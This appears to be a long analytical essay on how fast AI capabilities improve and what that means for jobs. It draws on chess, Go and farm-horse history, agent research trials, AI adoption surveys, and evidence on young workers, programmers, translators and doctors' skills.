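Most of these estimates concern AI that assists people. Kirgis and colleagues (2026) tested what AI can do on its own in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, using what they call a shadow evaluation. They gave agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The papers were unpublished, so the agents could not have learned the answers from them. The agents had six days and a budget of $3,000 for the use of AI models.

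The agents did all the engineering themselves. The original authors then judged the results as if they were conference submissions and rejected both, with scores of 2 ("reject") and 1 ("strong reject") out of 6 on the NeurIPS scale. Another run on one of the questions with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave a similar result, so the problem was probably not specific to Claude.

These results are consistent with AI being able to carry out research well before it can produce findings that experts value. According to ETV Bharat, METR similarly concluded that AI at Anthropic cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. Under these conditions, a research loop can work only if it includes people, who can choose the questions and throw out poor results.

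But two cases show very little about how often agents fail. Even if agents succeeded 78 percent of the time, they would fail twice in a row about one time in twenty. Rejection is also normal for human researchers. NeurIPS accepts roughly a quarter of the papers it receives, so two average submissions would both be rejected more than half of the time, though usually with better scores than these. The original authors know the questions better than any other reviewer, but they may also prefer their own approach. A human team also usually has months rather than six days.

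### OpenAI's data on its own research tasks

OpenAI's success rates for AI agents on its researchers' tasks cover far more work. Naam reports that the agents succeeded without help on 86 percent of tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. Over the first seven months of 2026, the 80 percent horizon, the length of task on which agents succeed 80 percent of the time, was about 15 minutes, and July was close to that average. An estimate based on GPT-5.6 Sol's ECI score would have been about four hours, 16 times as long.

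Naam concludes that fully autonomous AI research is not close, because an agent would have to complete many such tasks in a row over weeks or months. He finds the same pattern at Anthropic, where AI collaborates on or leads more than 90 percent of research tasks but completes none entirely by itself.

His argument is right about today's agents but makes longer tasks look harder than they are. If a four-to-eight-hour task consisted of 16 to 32 independent steps, each with an 86 percent chance of success, agents would finish only 1 to 9 percent of such tasks. OpenAI's figures were 13 percent in March and 35 percent in October. The agents must therefore catch and correct many of their own mistakes, so their success rates on short tasks don't reliably predict their success rates on long ones.

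The October figures also suggest that averages for the first seven months went out of date quickly. But a company that wants a project finished without supervision needs a success rate far above 35 percent. The feedback loop could still be strong even with a short horizon, because most of AI's contribution so far comes from helping people. An assistant that fails at one task in five can still save a lot of time if its mistakes are easy to spot.

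### Whether AI research resembles mathematics

Dwarkesh Patel responds to skeptics such as Naam by pointing to mathematics. Skeptics could have drawn wrongly pessimistic conclusions from AI's mathematical ability in 2023. Patel expects AI research to follow the same course as mathematics, because systems can check their answers and practice there too.

Naam accepts part of this. He expects AI to become superhuman wherever a computer can generate unlimited problems and check every answer without waiting for people or the physical world. His examples are formal mathematics and parts of computer science and coding. The question is how much of AI research meets these conditions.

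Some results in AI research can be checked quickly. A test can show within minutes whether a new program for a chip runs faster than the old one. Other results take much longer. If a computer can verify a proof in a minute but testing a new training method takes a day, a system can check 1,440 proofs in the time it takes to test one method. The test is also less conclusive than a verified proof, because a method that improves a small model may fail in a large one.

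Programs cannot check some parts of research, because nobody can prove that a question is worth asking or that an experiment measures what it should. Current models do worst on these parts. METR's staff found none of the models' designs for new AI tests useful, and Kirgis and colleagues' agents did all the engineering but failed to convince the original authors. If AI masters only the checkable parts, Cunningham and colleagues' model predicts a growth spurt that ends when the remaining parts delay the rest.

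The NanoGPT contest is a good test of the analogy because it resembles mathematics more closely than most AI research does. Every attempt gets an exact score, and the model is small enough to train repeatedly. Yet the agents stopped making progress after spending a few thousand dollars. That result shows only how far one generation of agents could get, just as a mathematics test in 2023 showed only what that year's models could do. The evidence would favor Patel if later agents kept finding improvements in the same contest well past the point where the current ones stopped.

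## How machines overtook horses, chess players and Go players

We can trace some older machines from their first weak versions to the point where people or animals could no longer compete. Andy Jones, a researcher at Anthropic (not the economist Charles Jones, who devised the growth model), drew on two of these histories in his December 2025 essay *Horses*. He argues that machines improve steadily but suddenly become equal to the people or animals doing the work.

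He wrote that engines improved gradually for two centuries with little effect on horses, and that 90 percent of US horses then disappeared between 1930 and 1950. Chess programs gained about 50 Elo points a year from 1985 on. A grandmaster could expect to win 90 percent of games against a computer in 2000 and to lose 90 percent ten years later. His last example was his own job, which included answering new colleagues' technical questions. Anthropic's model Claude took over most of that work within about six months.

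If he is right, steady progress in AI could replace people with little warning, even without an intelligence explosion. His short essay uses round numbers, but the records for chess and horses are good enough to check them.

### Why a steady climb changes results late

Solving the Elo formula for the rating lead *d* that goes with an expected score *E* gives

$$d = 400 \log_{10}\frac{E}{1-E}$$

For a score of 90 percent, the fraction is 9 and the lead is about 382 points. The table shows a program that starts 800 points behind a player and gains 50 points a year while the player's rating stays the same.

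| Year | Program's lead | Program's expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −800 | 1% |
| 4 | −600 | 3% |
| 8 | −400 | 9% |
| 12 | −200 | 24% |
| 16 | 0 | 50% |
| 20 | 200 | 76% |
| 24 | 400 | 91% |
| 28 | 600 | 97% |
| 32 | 800 | 99% |

After eight years the program has closed half the rating gap, but the player still scores 91 percent. After another eight, the player scores 50 percent. A gain of 50 rating points adds a third of a percentage point to the program's score at the start and 7 percentage points when the two are level.

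The mechanism works, but Andy Jones's numbers are inconsistent. To reverse a 90 percent score for the grandmaster, the program must erase a 382-point deficit and then build a 382-point lead, a gain of about 763 points. Doing that in ten years would take 76 points a year, but Jones gives a rate of 50. At that rate, the program would gain only 500 points in ten years, and the grandmaster would still score about 34 percent. The full reversal would take about 15 years.

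Because a draw counts as half a point, a player can score 90 percent by winning only 80 percent of the games and drawing the rest.

### Checking the chess dates

The Swedish Chess Computer Association rated programs by playing them against each other, mostly on ordinary computers. Its highest rating rose from 1631 in 1984 to 3573 in 2020, an average of 54 points a year, so Andy Jones's figure of 50 is about right for that period. The top rating then rose only 13 more points by the end of 2023.

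*Historic trends in chess AI*, by the research group AI Impacts, found no sudden jump in this series between 1984 and 2018 that was worth ten or more years of progress at the usual rate. The largest jump, in 2008, was worth four years, and part of it came from faster computers that the association introduced at the same time.

The next table uses the association's ratings to estimate how two players would have done against the best program on the list. One player is rated 2500, the minimum for the grandmaster title, and the other 2851, Garry Kasparov's peak.

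| Year | Best program | Score of a 2500 grandmaster | Score of Kasparov at his peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 2138 | 89% | 98% |
| 2000 | 2607 | 35% | 80% |
| 2006 | 2902 | 9% | 43% |
| 2010 | 3227 | 1.5% | 10% |

For a typical grandmaster, the reversal took from 1990 to 2006, close to the 15 years the formula gives. By 2000 such a player was already weaker than the computer. For Kasparov it took only from 1998 to 2008, because the top computer rating jumped by about 300 points in the final year. Andy Jones's figure of ten years therefore fits the world's best player but not a typical grandmaster.

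Matches between people and machines suggest earlier dates. Regan writes in *Rating Computer Science Via Chess* that in the late 1980s Deep Thought became the first computer to beat a grandmaster in regular play and earn a grandmaster-level rating. Its successor Deep Blue won a game against Kasparov in 1996 and a match in 1997. In July 2000, Deep Junior scored 4.5 points out of 9 against grandmasters with an average rating of 2702. According to Andy Jones, a grandmaster would still have won 90 percent of games against computers that year.

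The last known human win against a top chess program under normal tournament conditions came in November 2005. That was less than ten years after Kasparov's first loss to Deep Blue, so the matches support a transition of about a decade, but it started and ended several years before his dates.

One reason for the difference is that Deep Blue ran on special hardware far more powerful than the computers on the Swedish list. Another is the small number of games. Regan counts only a few hundred in forty years of notable human–computer matches, so he also rated players by the quality of their moves, as evaluated by a strong chess program. On that measure, Deep Blue played at 2850 ± 190 in the 1997 match and Kasparov at 2585 ± 260. These ranges overlap, so it is uncertain whether Deep Blue was the better player when it won.

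The steady trend didn't make the overtaking easy to predict either. In 1990, a group of chess programmers concluded from experiments that searching more moves ahead would not produce world championship play in the foreseeable future unless programs also gained more chess knowledge. But the Deep Thought team projected that deeper search would bring a rating of 3400. Regan places the actual result, Deep Blue, between the two forecasts.

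### Counting horses

The census does not support the claim that 90 percent of American horses disappeared between 1930 and 1950. The table shows the counts in the US Department of Agriculture's *Horses and Mules*.

| Year | Horses and mules on US farms | Change since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 1920 | 25.2 million | |
| 1930 | 18.9 million | −6.3 million |
| 1940 | 13.9 million | −5.0 million |
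| 1950 | 7.6 million | −6.3 million |
| 1959 | 3.0 million | −4.7 million |

The number of horses and mules on farms fell by 60 percent between 1930 and 1950, and the number of horses alone fell by the same percentage. It took from 1920 to 1959 for the number to fall by nearly 90 percent. Farms lost about five or six million animals in each decade, so the decline was close to linear. The table leaves out horses in cities, but Time magazine put their usual number at only 1.8 million in the 1920s.

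Andy Jones is right that engines improved for a long time without reducing the number of horses. American farms had 4.3 million horses and mules in 1840 and almost six times as many in 1920, after eighty years of progress in steam power. Rising demand for a kind of worker is therefore weak evidence that machines will not replace it later.

His case looks better if one counts the work instead of the animals. *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms* (Csorba, 1959) reports that about 3.5 million horse-drawn corn and cotton planters covered an average of 36 acres each in 1941. In 1956, about 690,000 covered an average of 16 acres each. The total area fell by 91 percent, from 124 million acres to 11 million. For horse-drawn mowers, it fell by 96 percent. The number of horses and mules fell by only 72 percent over the same period, because many farmers kept animals they seldom used. Two thirds of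 the farms that still worked horses or mules in 1956 did so on fewer than ten days that year.

Farmers began breeding fewer horses much earlier. USDA's *Specified Livestock on Farms by Age and Sex Groups* shows that the number of horses under two years old fell by 57 percent between 1920 and 1925, while the total number of horses fell by 17 percent. Farmers kept using the horses they had but stopped replacing them. *Time* reported that the USDA responded by advising farmers to breed more mares. By the end of the decade, the decline was so far along that the Census Bureau's *1930 Census of Agriculture* included a study of its causes. If an occupation declined in the same way, hiring would fall years before total employment did.

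Some local declines were also faster than the smooth national one. In Illinois the number of horses and mules fell by 78 percent between 1930 and 1950. In Mississippi it fell by only 17 percent over the same period, then by 64 percent in the next nine years. Csorba explains that labor in the South was cheap and that many farmers grew cotton or tobacco on plots too small to pay for a tractor. Tractors could do the work long before it was worth buying one for a small farm. A 1943 study in the South found that tractors saved up to half the operating cost per acre on some jobs, but only a farmer with enough acres could earn back the purchase price.

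Nationally, the number of tractors rose from 246,000 in 1920 to 4.69 million in 1954, when tractors outnumbered horses and mules, according to Southeast AgNet (2026). Tractors therefore replaced horses quickly on many individual farms but slowly across the country, which resembles Noah Smith's picture of automation as a long series of rapid changes.

### The whole human range and one player's share of it

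Chess programs improved steadily from the level of a human beginner to beyond the best human in about 49 years, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020). The period starts in 1957 with a program rated about 800 and ends in 2006, when the program Rybka was rated 2902, higher than any human before or since. The starting date is uncertain because it comes from a chart by Hans Moravec that gives no source for its early ratings.

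Other tasks took less time. Grace (2020) studied Go in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, and *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (AI Impacts, 2020) covered a strategy video game. Summaries by AI Impacts (2020) add draughts and recognizing objects in photographs, and Grace (2015) gives a rough figure for backgammon in *The slow traversal of ‘human-level’*.

| Task | Range crossed | Time |
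|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner to superhuman | About 49 years |
| English draughts | Beginner to superhuman | More than 30 years |
| Go | Beginner to superhuman | More than 30 years |
| StarCraft | Beginner to high professional | About 21 years |
| Backgammon | Beginner to superhuman | About 20 years |
| Classifying photographs | Untrained to trained human | 3 years |

Grace concluded in 2015 that AI usually crosses the human range slowly, and that general AI would therefore need some time to get from minimally competent work to AI research. Most of her examples are games, which may not be typical. AI crossed the human range on the photograph test in only three years, though that test covers a narrower range of skill.

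Go also progressed less evenly than chess. In May 2017, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player. A version announced that October won 89 of 100 games against the May version, which corresponds to a gain of about 363 Elo points in five months. Chess programs needed about seven years to gain as much. Games between two versions of one program can exaggerate progress against people, and the hardware varied enormously. According to computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*, programs at one event in 2014 ran on two-core laptops, while AlphaGo used 1,202 processors in a 2015 match. Even so, Go programs clearly improved faster in this final period than decades of earlier progress would have suggested.

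The transition for each player can be much shorter than the 49 years in chess. Human ratings run from about 800 to the record of 2882, a span of 2,082 points. A program that gains 50 points a year needs 42 years to cross that span. But any one player goes from scoring 90 percent against it to scoring 10 percent while the program gains 763 points, which takes 15 years. Two players whose ratings differ by 1,000 points go through this transition 20 years apart. The master David Levy won a bet in 1978 by defeating the best program of the time, but lost all four games against Deep Thought eleven years later. By then, programs had been beating beginners for decades, and Kasparov would remain stronger than the best programs for several more years.

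A reader of Grace's 2015 article objected that the wide range of human ratings partly reflects training. A grandmaster has studied chess for years, unlike a beginner, so the gap between their ratings is a poor measure of how much people differ in general intelligence. If people with equal training differ much less, a general AI system could cross that narrower range faster than chess programs crossed theirs. Grace also thought general AI might move faster, because by a very rough estimate, larger brains add far more playing strength than larger computers did.

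METR's success curve has the same shape as the Elo curve, so it allows a similar calculation for language models. If each doubling of task length cuts the odds of success by 45 percent, a model's success rate on a task of fixed length rises from 10 to 90 percent after a little over seven doublings of the time horizon. With one doubling every four months, this takes about two and a half years, compared with 15 years for a chess player gaining 50 Elo points a year. The estimate applies only to tasks like METR's.

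### What happened to the players

For a while, a person and a chess program together played better than either alone. Kasparov introduced this form of chess in 1998 with a match in which he and his opponent each consulted a computer. In a 2005 online tournament that allowed any combination of people and machines, two American amateurs with three computers finished ahead of grandmasters who also had programs. Kasparov later wrote that a good method of working with the machine had mattered more than skill at chess.

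This advantage shrank as programs improved. Suppose a human partner corrects 30 percent of a program's mistakes but replaces 1 percent of its good moves with worse ones. If the program makes ten mistakes in a hundred moves, the partner corrects three and adds about one. If the program makes only one mistake, the partner corrects 0.3 on average and still adds about one, so the team is weaker than the program alone. By the mid-2010s, human help seems to have added little in games at normal speed, although too few tournaments with such teams took place to date the change exactly. Workers who now do better with AI than AI does alone could lose that advantage in the same way.

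As vazquez nunez points out in a LessWrong post, machines have not taken over chess players' jobs in any meaningful way, and human chess has flourished online. At most a few hundred people at a time watch the yearly computer championship. Spectators want to see people compete, and a machine that plays better moves doesn't offer them that. In terms of the three senses of displacement, programs outperformed chess players but did not take their jobs.

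The same seemed to be true of Go after AlphaGo defeated Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in history, in March 2016. Commentators and teachers began to use programs to explain games. But the programs also caused problems. Lee retired in 2019 and said that even the best human player could no longer be number one. In 2018, the referee of an online European team event accused Carlo Metta of secretly using a program, voided his results and excluded him. The evidence, which other players disputed, was that his moves resembled a program's more closely online than in face-to-face games.

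Go players also seem to have become better at the game. *Can superhuman AI help us improve?*, by the blogger tuesdaybornwhale, discusses a 2023 study in which Minkyu Shin and colleagues used a superhuman program to evaluate millions of moves that professionals had played since 1950. Players made better moves after such programs appeared, and more often chose moves that nobody had tried before. Karlsson connects the change to Leela Zero, a free program that showed players the moves it was evaluating, rather than to AlphaGo's victories.

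Go players' measured improvement is evidence against the idea that people always lose a skill once machines surpass them. But a program that rates moves tends to rate those like its own higher, so some of the improvement may be imitation. Go players also had strong reasons to keep practicing, because tournaments forbid outside help. An office worker who is allowed to use AI all day has less reason to practice without it.

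### Where the comparison with horses fails

American farms used horses mainly for their pulling power, and when tractors supplied that power more cheaply, the horses could not learn other work. The farmers who had driven them learned to operate, maintain and repair engines, according to Southeast AgNet. Tractors thus gave these farmers a different job, or at least a different way of doing the old one.

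Horses also had no say in what became of them. An owner had reason to keep a working horse only while its work was worth more than its feed and care. Csorba reports that slaughterhouses made animal food, mostly for dogs and cats, from about 40 percent of the horses and mules that disappeared from farms between 1948 and 1958. People who lose their jobs, by contrast, remain consumers and citizens who can vote for taxes and benefits. They may also own savings, land or shares in the companies that build the machines. A farmer whose own machine does the work still gets the harvest.

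These differences protect people only under certain conditions. Changing occupation helps only if people can still do some other work better or more cheaply than machines and have time to learn it. The tractor replaced muscle but left farmers a great deal of work that needed judgment and skill. If machines could also learn the new jobs as quickly as people do, people would have much less work to move into. Ownership helps only those who own enough to live on, and most working people get most of their income from wages.

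## What has happened to jobs, tasks and skills so far

Most people whose work AI can partly do still have their jobs. In the largest test so far, AI models gave usable answers to more than half of the written tasks taken from American jobs. Yet about four in five American firms reported not using AI in the summer of 2026, and employment in the occupations most exposed to it was still growing. The clearest decline in employment is among workers in their early twenties, and economists disagree about whether AI caused it.

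### Crashing waves and rising tides

Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, ask whether AI improves at ordinary work suddenly or gradually. The MIT FutureTech group includes Neil Thompson, who also co-wrote the study of computing power in chess and weather prediction. In a "crashing wave," models quickly go from nearly always failing at certain tasks to nearly always succeeding. In a "rising tide," they get somewhat better at almost everything at once.

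The tasks come from O*NET, a US Department of Labor database that lists what people in each occupation do. GPT-4 picked out the 63 percent of tasks on which a language model could cut the time needed by at least 10 percent. GPT-5 then turned each of these into concrete assignments of about 150 words that contained all the information needed to complete them. The results cover 6,648 tasks and 41 models released between June 2023 and August 2025.

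The researchers recruited raters online, all Americans with at least six months of experience in the occupation. Each rater confirmed that an assignment was realistic, estimated how long it would take a person, and graded five answers without being told that AI had written them. Raters graded each answer from 1 to 9, based on how a manager would see it. A 7 meant that the answer was good enough to use without edits, an 8 that it matched an average worker's, and a 9 that it was better than an average worker's.

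Across more than 60,000 ratings, 60 percent of answers scored at least 7, half scored at least 8, and 27 percent scored 9. Success depended only weakly on the length of the task. The fitted curve is

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = 1.02 - 0.27\,\log_{10} T$$

where *p* is the chance of a usable answer and *T* is the time in minutes that a person would need.

| Time a person needs | Usable without edits |
|---|---|
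| 5 minutes | 70% |
| 1 hour | 63% |
| 8 hours | 57% |
| 40 hours | 53% |

These figures average over old and new models. The best models available in the second quarter of 2024 succeeded at about 60 percent of tasks that take a person an hour and a half, and the best available in the third quarter of 2025 succeeded at more than 70 percent. Success rates rose by 8 to 10 percentage points a year, depending on task length. Newer models improved about equally on short and long tasks, whereas larger models beat smaller ones mainly on short tasks.

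Mertens and colleagues project that, if this pace continues, the best models will give usable answers to 88 to 97 percent of such tasks by 2030, and better-than-average answers to 78 to 91 percent. They call this projection an upper bound, because growth in computing power may slow. In an earlier version of the study, which ZDNET's *New MIT jobs report* (2026) covered in April, they had projected 80 to 95 percent by 2029.

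### What the slope means for suddenness

In the MIT data, the odds of success are 24 percent lower for a task that takes ten times as long. When Mertens and colleagues fitted the same kind of curve to METR's data, the odds were 66 percent lower. With a steep curve like METR's, models go much faster from almost always failing a given task to almost always completing it as they improve.

The table follows a task at which models succeed 10 percent of the time. The flat column uses the MIT slope and pace. The steep column uses the slope from METR's data and assumes that the time horizon doubles every four months.

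| Years later | Flat curve | Steep curve |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 19% | 44% |
| 4 | 32% | 85% |
| 6 | 49% | 97% |
| 8 | 66% | Over 99% |
| 12 | 89% | Over 99% |

On the steep curve, the success rate takes about four and a half years to rise from 10 to 90 percent, and on the flat one about twelve. (The earlier comparison with chess players assumed an even steeper slope, which gave two and a half years.) The task length that models can handle at a given success rate doubles faster in the MIT data, every 2.7 months. But because the curve is so flat, one doubling raises success on a given task by only about 2 percentage points. Doubling times are therefore a poor way to compare the two studies, and Mertens and colleagues prefer to measure progress by the change in success rates.

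When AI improves gradually across many tasks at once, workers get more warning but have fewer kinds of work to move to. In the MIT projection, models started in 2024 with success rates of 67 percent on the shortest tasks, which take about six minutes, and 44 percent on the longest, which take about five days. At the measured pace, the longest tasks would reach 90 percent only about two and a half years after the shortest. If employers hand over a task once AI reaches that rate, written tasks of every length could become automatable within a few years of each other, even though AI improves slowly at each one.

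The curve may be steeper than it looks. Errors in raters' estimates of task length flatten it, although Mertens and colleagues calculate that the typical estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5 to explain the whole difference from METR's results. The assignments may be a bigger problem. Much of a week-long task consists of finding information, opening files and talking to people, but here a model received everything it needed in one paragraph and answered in at most 700 words. This may have removed what makes long tasks hard. MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior view* itself reports that AI still fails at more than 95 percent of remote freelance projects, which are complete pieces of work for a client.

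The study is evidence that machines increasingly match or outperform people at self-contained writing tasks. But reliability was low even on these tasks, and the best models of 2025 could reach an 80 percent success rate only on tasks of up to about five minutes. The study didn't measure whether anyone lost work.

### How many firms use AI

The US Census Bureau surveys about 1.2 million businesses on whether they used AI in the past two weeks. The Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that between 17 and 20 percent did so from December 2025 to May 2026, as did 37 percent of firms with at least 250 employees. Poets&Quants for Undergrads' *TIME's 2026 Best Colleges Ranking* gives a later, second-hand figure of 21.7 percent in July, up from 17.7 percent in January, from an analysis of the same survey by the office-space company WeWork.

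The longer trend is hard to read because the Census Bureau changed its question in November 2025, from AI use "in producing goods or services" to use in any business function. Poleg, who charts the series, warns that the resulting jump reflects the new definition, not faster adoption. The Federal Reserve (2026) reports that adoption under the old question had grown by 3.9 percentage points in a year, from about 6 to almost 10 percent. Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That's not happening* reported that adoption then dipped in the autumn of 2025, especially at the largest firms. The capability indices kept rising throughout, so adoption doesn't follow capability closely.

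Other surveys give much higher numbers, mainly because they count something else. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares the 18 percent of firms that used AI at the end of 2025 with the 41 percent of individuals who said they used generative AI for work. The 18 percent is a Census figure, in which a bakery with five employees counts as much as a bank with 50,000. Weighting firms by employment raises it to 32 percent, according to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*. The same paper found that 57 percent of the firms using AI did so in three or fewer business functions. A Goldman Sachs survey gives 86 percent, but it covers only small businesses that had taken part in the bank's training program.

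Few executives report that AI has changed the size of their workforce. @IT's *AIで生産性は上がらない？* (2026) describes a survey of about 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, published by the National Bureau of Economic Research. More than 90 percent reported that AI had no effect on employment at their firm between 2023 and 2025. They expected AI to reduce employment by 0.7 percent over the following three years, while American employees asked the same question expected an increase of 0.5 percent. In the Goldman Sachs survey, which The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) covered in late October, 84 percent of owners who used AI reported no change in staff, 6 percent had cut jobs and 5 percent had added some.

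But owners may not count a job they never advertised as a job cut. PYMNTS's *New Data Shows Small Businesses Use AI to Grow Without Hiring* reports that when small firms were asked about this directly, they were about four times as likely to have skipped a hire because of AI as to have laid somebody off.

### Young workers in exposed occupations

Skipped hires mostly affect people who don't have a job yet. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, looked for this effect in ADP payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million employees a month up to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by exposure, a rating of how much of the work a language model could help with or take over.

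From November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, to June 2026, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 percent in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. Their employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19 percent lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others (0.89/1.10 = 0.81). This shortfall was 15 percent a year earlier. Older workers showed no comparable gap, and employment across all ages grew by 4 percent in the most exposed fifth of occupations.

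The gap comes from firms hiring fewer young workers in exposed occupations. Those already employed didn't leave or lose their jobs more often than others. American farmers similarly stopped breeding horses years before they gave up the ones they had. Employment fell mainly in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them, and was flat or rising where they mostly use it to help them work.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues stress that these are descriptive facts, not estimates of what AI caused. In firms with records since 2018, young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. When they compare only occupations with similar shares of college graduates, the difference shrinks to 9 points, only slightly more than the margin of error. Education might be the cause, for example because demand for graduates fell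 for reasons other than AI. Or AI might affect graduates' jobs more, since language models are good at the knowledge people learn from books. The gap is also larger in the ADP data than in national surveys.

### Remote work as a rival explanation

Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, blame working from home. New employees need supervision and learn from colleagues, and both are harder at a distance, so a firm with many remote jobs has reason to prefer experienced people. The jobs people can do from home are also largely the jobs AI can help with. When occupations are ranked by exposure to remote work and by exposure to AI, the rank correlation is 0.77, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

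One study estimated the effects of AI and remote work on junior hiring, using 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. High exposure to AI and high exposure to remote work each predict a fall of about 5 percentage points in the junior share of new hires by 2025 when analysed separately. When both are included in the same analysis, the remote-work effect remains, but the AI effect shrinks sharply and is often statistically indistinguishable from zero.

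The economist David Deming points out in Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* that junior hiring started to decline in early 2022, months before ChatGPT was released. This timing supports the case that AI didn't cause the decline. OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) reports that a New York Fed analysis also linked graduate unemployment to remote work rather than AI.

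Brynjolfsson and colleagues ran the same kind of test on their payroll data, using Lambert and Schindler's own measure of remote work, and the difference shrank only from 18 points to 15. The two studies measure different things, which may explain part of the disagreement. The share of juniors among new hires falls when firms hire more experienced people, even if they hire as many juniors as before. Lambert and Schindler's data also end in 2025, while the payroll gap kept widening in 2026. Remote work and AI may both have contributed. The shift to remote work mostly happened in 2020 and 2021, so it doesn't easily explain a gap that is still growing five years later, and AI doesn't easily explain a decline that began before anybody used it.

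If AI were keeping many graduates out of work, their unemployment rate should rise. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, examined a national household survey for June, July and August 2026, when a new class of graduates was looking for jobs. Unemployment among recent graduates did not jump compared with earlier summers, or rise significantly relative to older graduates or to young people without a degree. Counting people who wanted a job but had stopped looking didn't change the result.

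This is consistent with the payroll data. When a graduate can't find work as a programmer and takes a job in a shop instead, employment in an exposed occupation is lower, but unemployment is no higher. Together, the two studies suggest that some young people have lost access to certain careers, but the evidence that they have lost work in general is weak.

The newest research hasn't settled the matter. *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026) cites a German article from October by Arntz, Dinelli and Schlenker, with an "all-clear with reservations" for job entrants in its title. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (November 2026) argues that job losses from a new technology show up before the jobs it creates, many of which are in firms that don't exist yet. The payroll study's main results leave out new firms, because they follow only firms that existed throughout the period. Brynjolfsson and colleagues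 found similar patterns when they let firms enter and leave the sample, though ADP's customers may not include many new businesses.

### More code than software

AI has probably changed daily work more in programming than in any other occupation, so if faster work leads to more products, software output should have grown. In a 2026 study, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI tools raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180 percent but the number of software releases by only 30 percent. According to MIT Sloan's summary, *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, downloads did not rise correspondingly.

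One explanation is that writing code is only part of the work. If coding took 36 percent of the time needed for a release, doing it 2.8 times as fast would yield 30 percent more releases, provided everything else continued at the old speed. Programmers would then spend most of their time deciding what to build, reviewing and testing. Another explanation is that AI makes code longer without making it do more, which also makes Anthropic's figures on merged code hard to interpret. The flat downloads suggest a third explanation, that users need only so many new programs.

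Employment figures fit the idea that coding was the easier part of software work to replace. IntuitionLabs (2026), a vendor that cites the magazine IEEE Spectrum, reports that the number of American programmers fell by 27.5 percent between 2023 and 2025, while the number of software developers, who also design programs, fell by only 0.3 percent. The figures don't establish that AI took the jobs, because some of the decline could be a change in job titles, and interest rates and earlier overhiring also affected technology firms in those years.

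### Translators, before and after

Translation has a longer record than programming, because free machine translation was in wide use years before ChatGPT. Quality improved in steps. In 2016 Google replaced its older system with a neural network that, according to its engineers, made 60 percent fewer errors on simple, isolated sentences. Two years later Microsoft claimed that its system matched human translators on Chinese news. When Samuel Läubli and colleagues then showed professional translators whole articles instead of single sentences, they clearly preferred the human versions. The machine did worst at keeping a text consistent from one sentence to the next.

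Language models have since narrowed that gap and made translators faster. In a 2024 experiment by Ali Merali with 300 professional translators, each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model cut the time per task by about 12 percent and raised the quality of the work. As in chess, exponential growth in computing power brought steady gains, but here people benefited, especially the weaker translators.

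Employment of interpreters and translators grew during most of this period. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics counted about 51,000 in 2008 and about 78,000 in 2023. Carl Benedikt Frey and Pedro Llanos-Paredes compared American regions with different levels of Google Translate use and found that translator employment grew more slowly where use rose more. They estimate that there would have been about 28,000 more translators without Google Translate. So an occupation can lose work to a machine and still grow, as long as demand adds more work than the machine takes over. Their regional comparison is better evidence of cause than a national trend, although regions that adopted the tool quickly may have differed in other ways.

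Prices and incomes seem to have fallen before the number of jobs did. Agencies increasingly send translators machine drafts to correct, and pay less per word for this work, known as post-editing. In a 2024 survey by Britain's Society of Authors, 36 percent of translators said they had lost work to generative AI, and 43 percent said their income had fallen because of it. Members who felt affected were probably more likely to answer. Dandan Qiao and colleagues have firmer evidence from a large freelance platform, where translators got fewer jobs and earned less after ChatGPT appeared, while web developers got more jobs and earned more. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) cites a finding that freelance advertisements for writing and programming fell by about 21 percent between 2023 and 2025.

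Qiao and colleagues use what they call an inflection point to explain the contrast. Until AI reaches a certain quality, improvements benefit workers by making them more productive. After that, customers can do without the workers, and each further improvement leaves the workers worse off. Teams that paired people with chess programs went through something similar, and web developers could too.

The work left for translators and interpreters is mostly work where mistakes have serious consequences or where the customer wants a person. Courts and hospitals need interpreters who are accountable for what they say, and publishers still commission literary translations. Some of the work is protected by law, such as a 2024 US rule that requires health care providers to have a qualified person check machine translations of critical texts. Machines now translate routine texts faster and more cheaply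 than people do, and many freelancers have lost paid work, but the occupation has not collapsed the way work for horses did.

### Losing skills and never gaining them

Much of the concern about skill loss goes back to a 2025 study of colonoscopies by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*. In a colonoscopy, a doctor searches the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. At the end of 2021, four Polish centers introduced an AI system that marks suspicious spots on the screen. They then used it on some days and not on others, so the researchers could compare how well the same 19 experienced doctors did without it before and after they had got used to it.

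In the three months before, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of 795 patients. In the three months after, they found one in 22.4 percent of the 648 patients they examined without AI. The drop of 6 percentage points has a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. The researchers suggest that the doctors had come to rely on the marks and searched less attentively when there were none.

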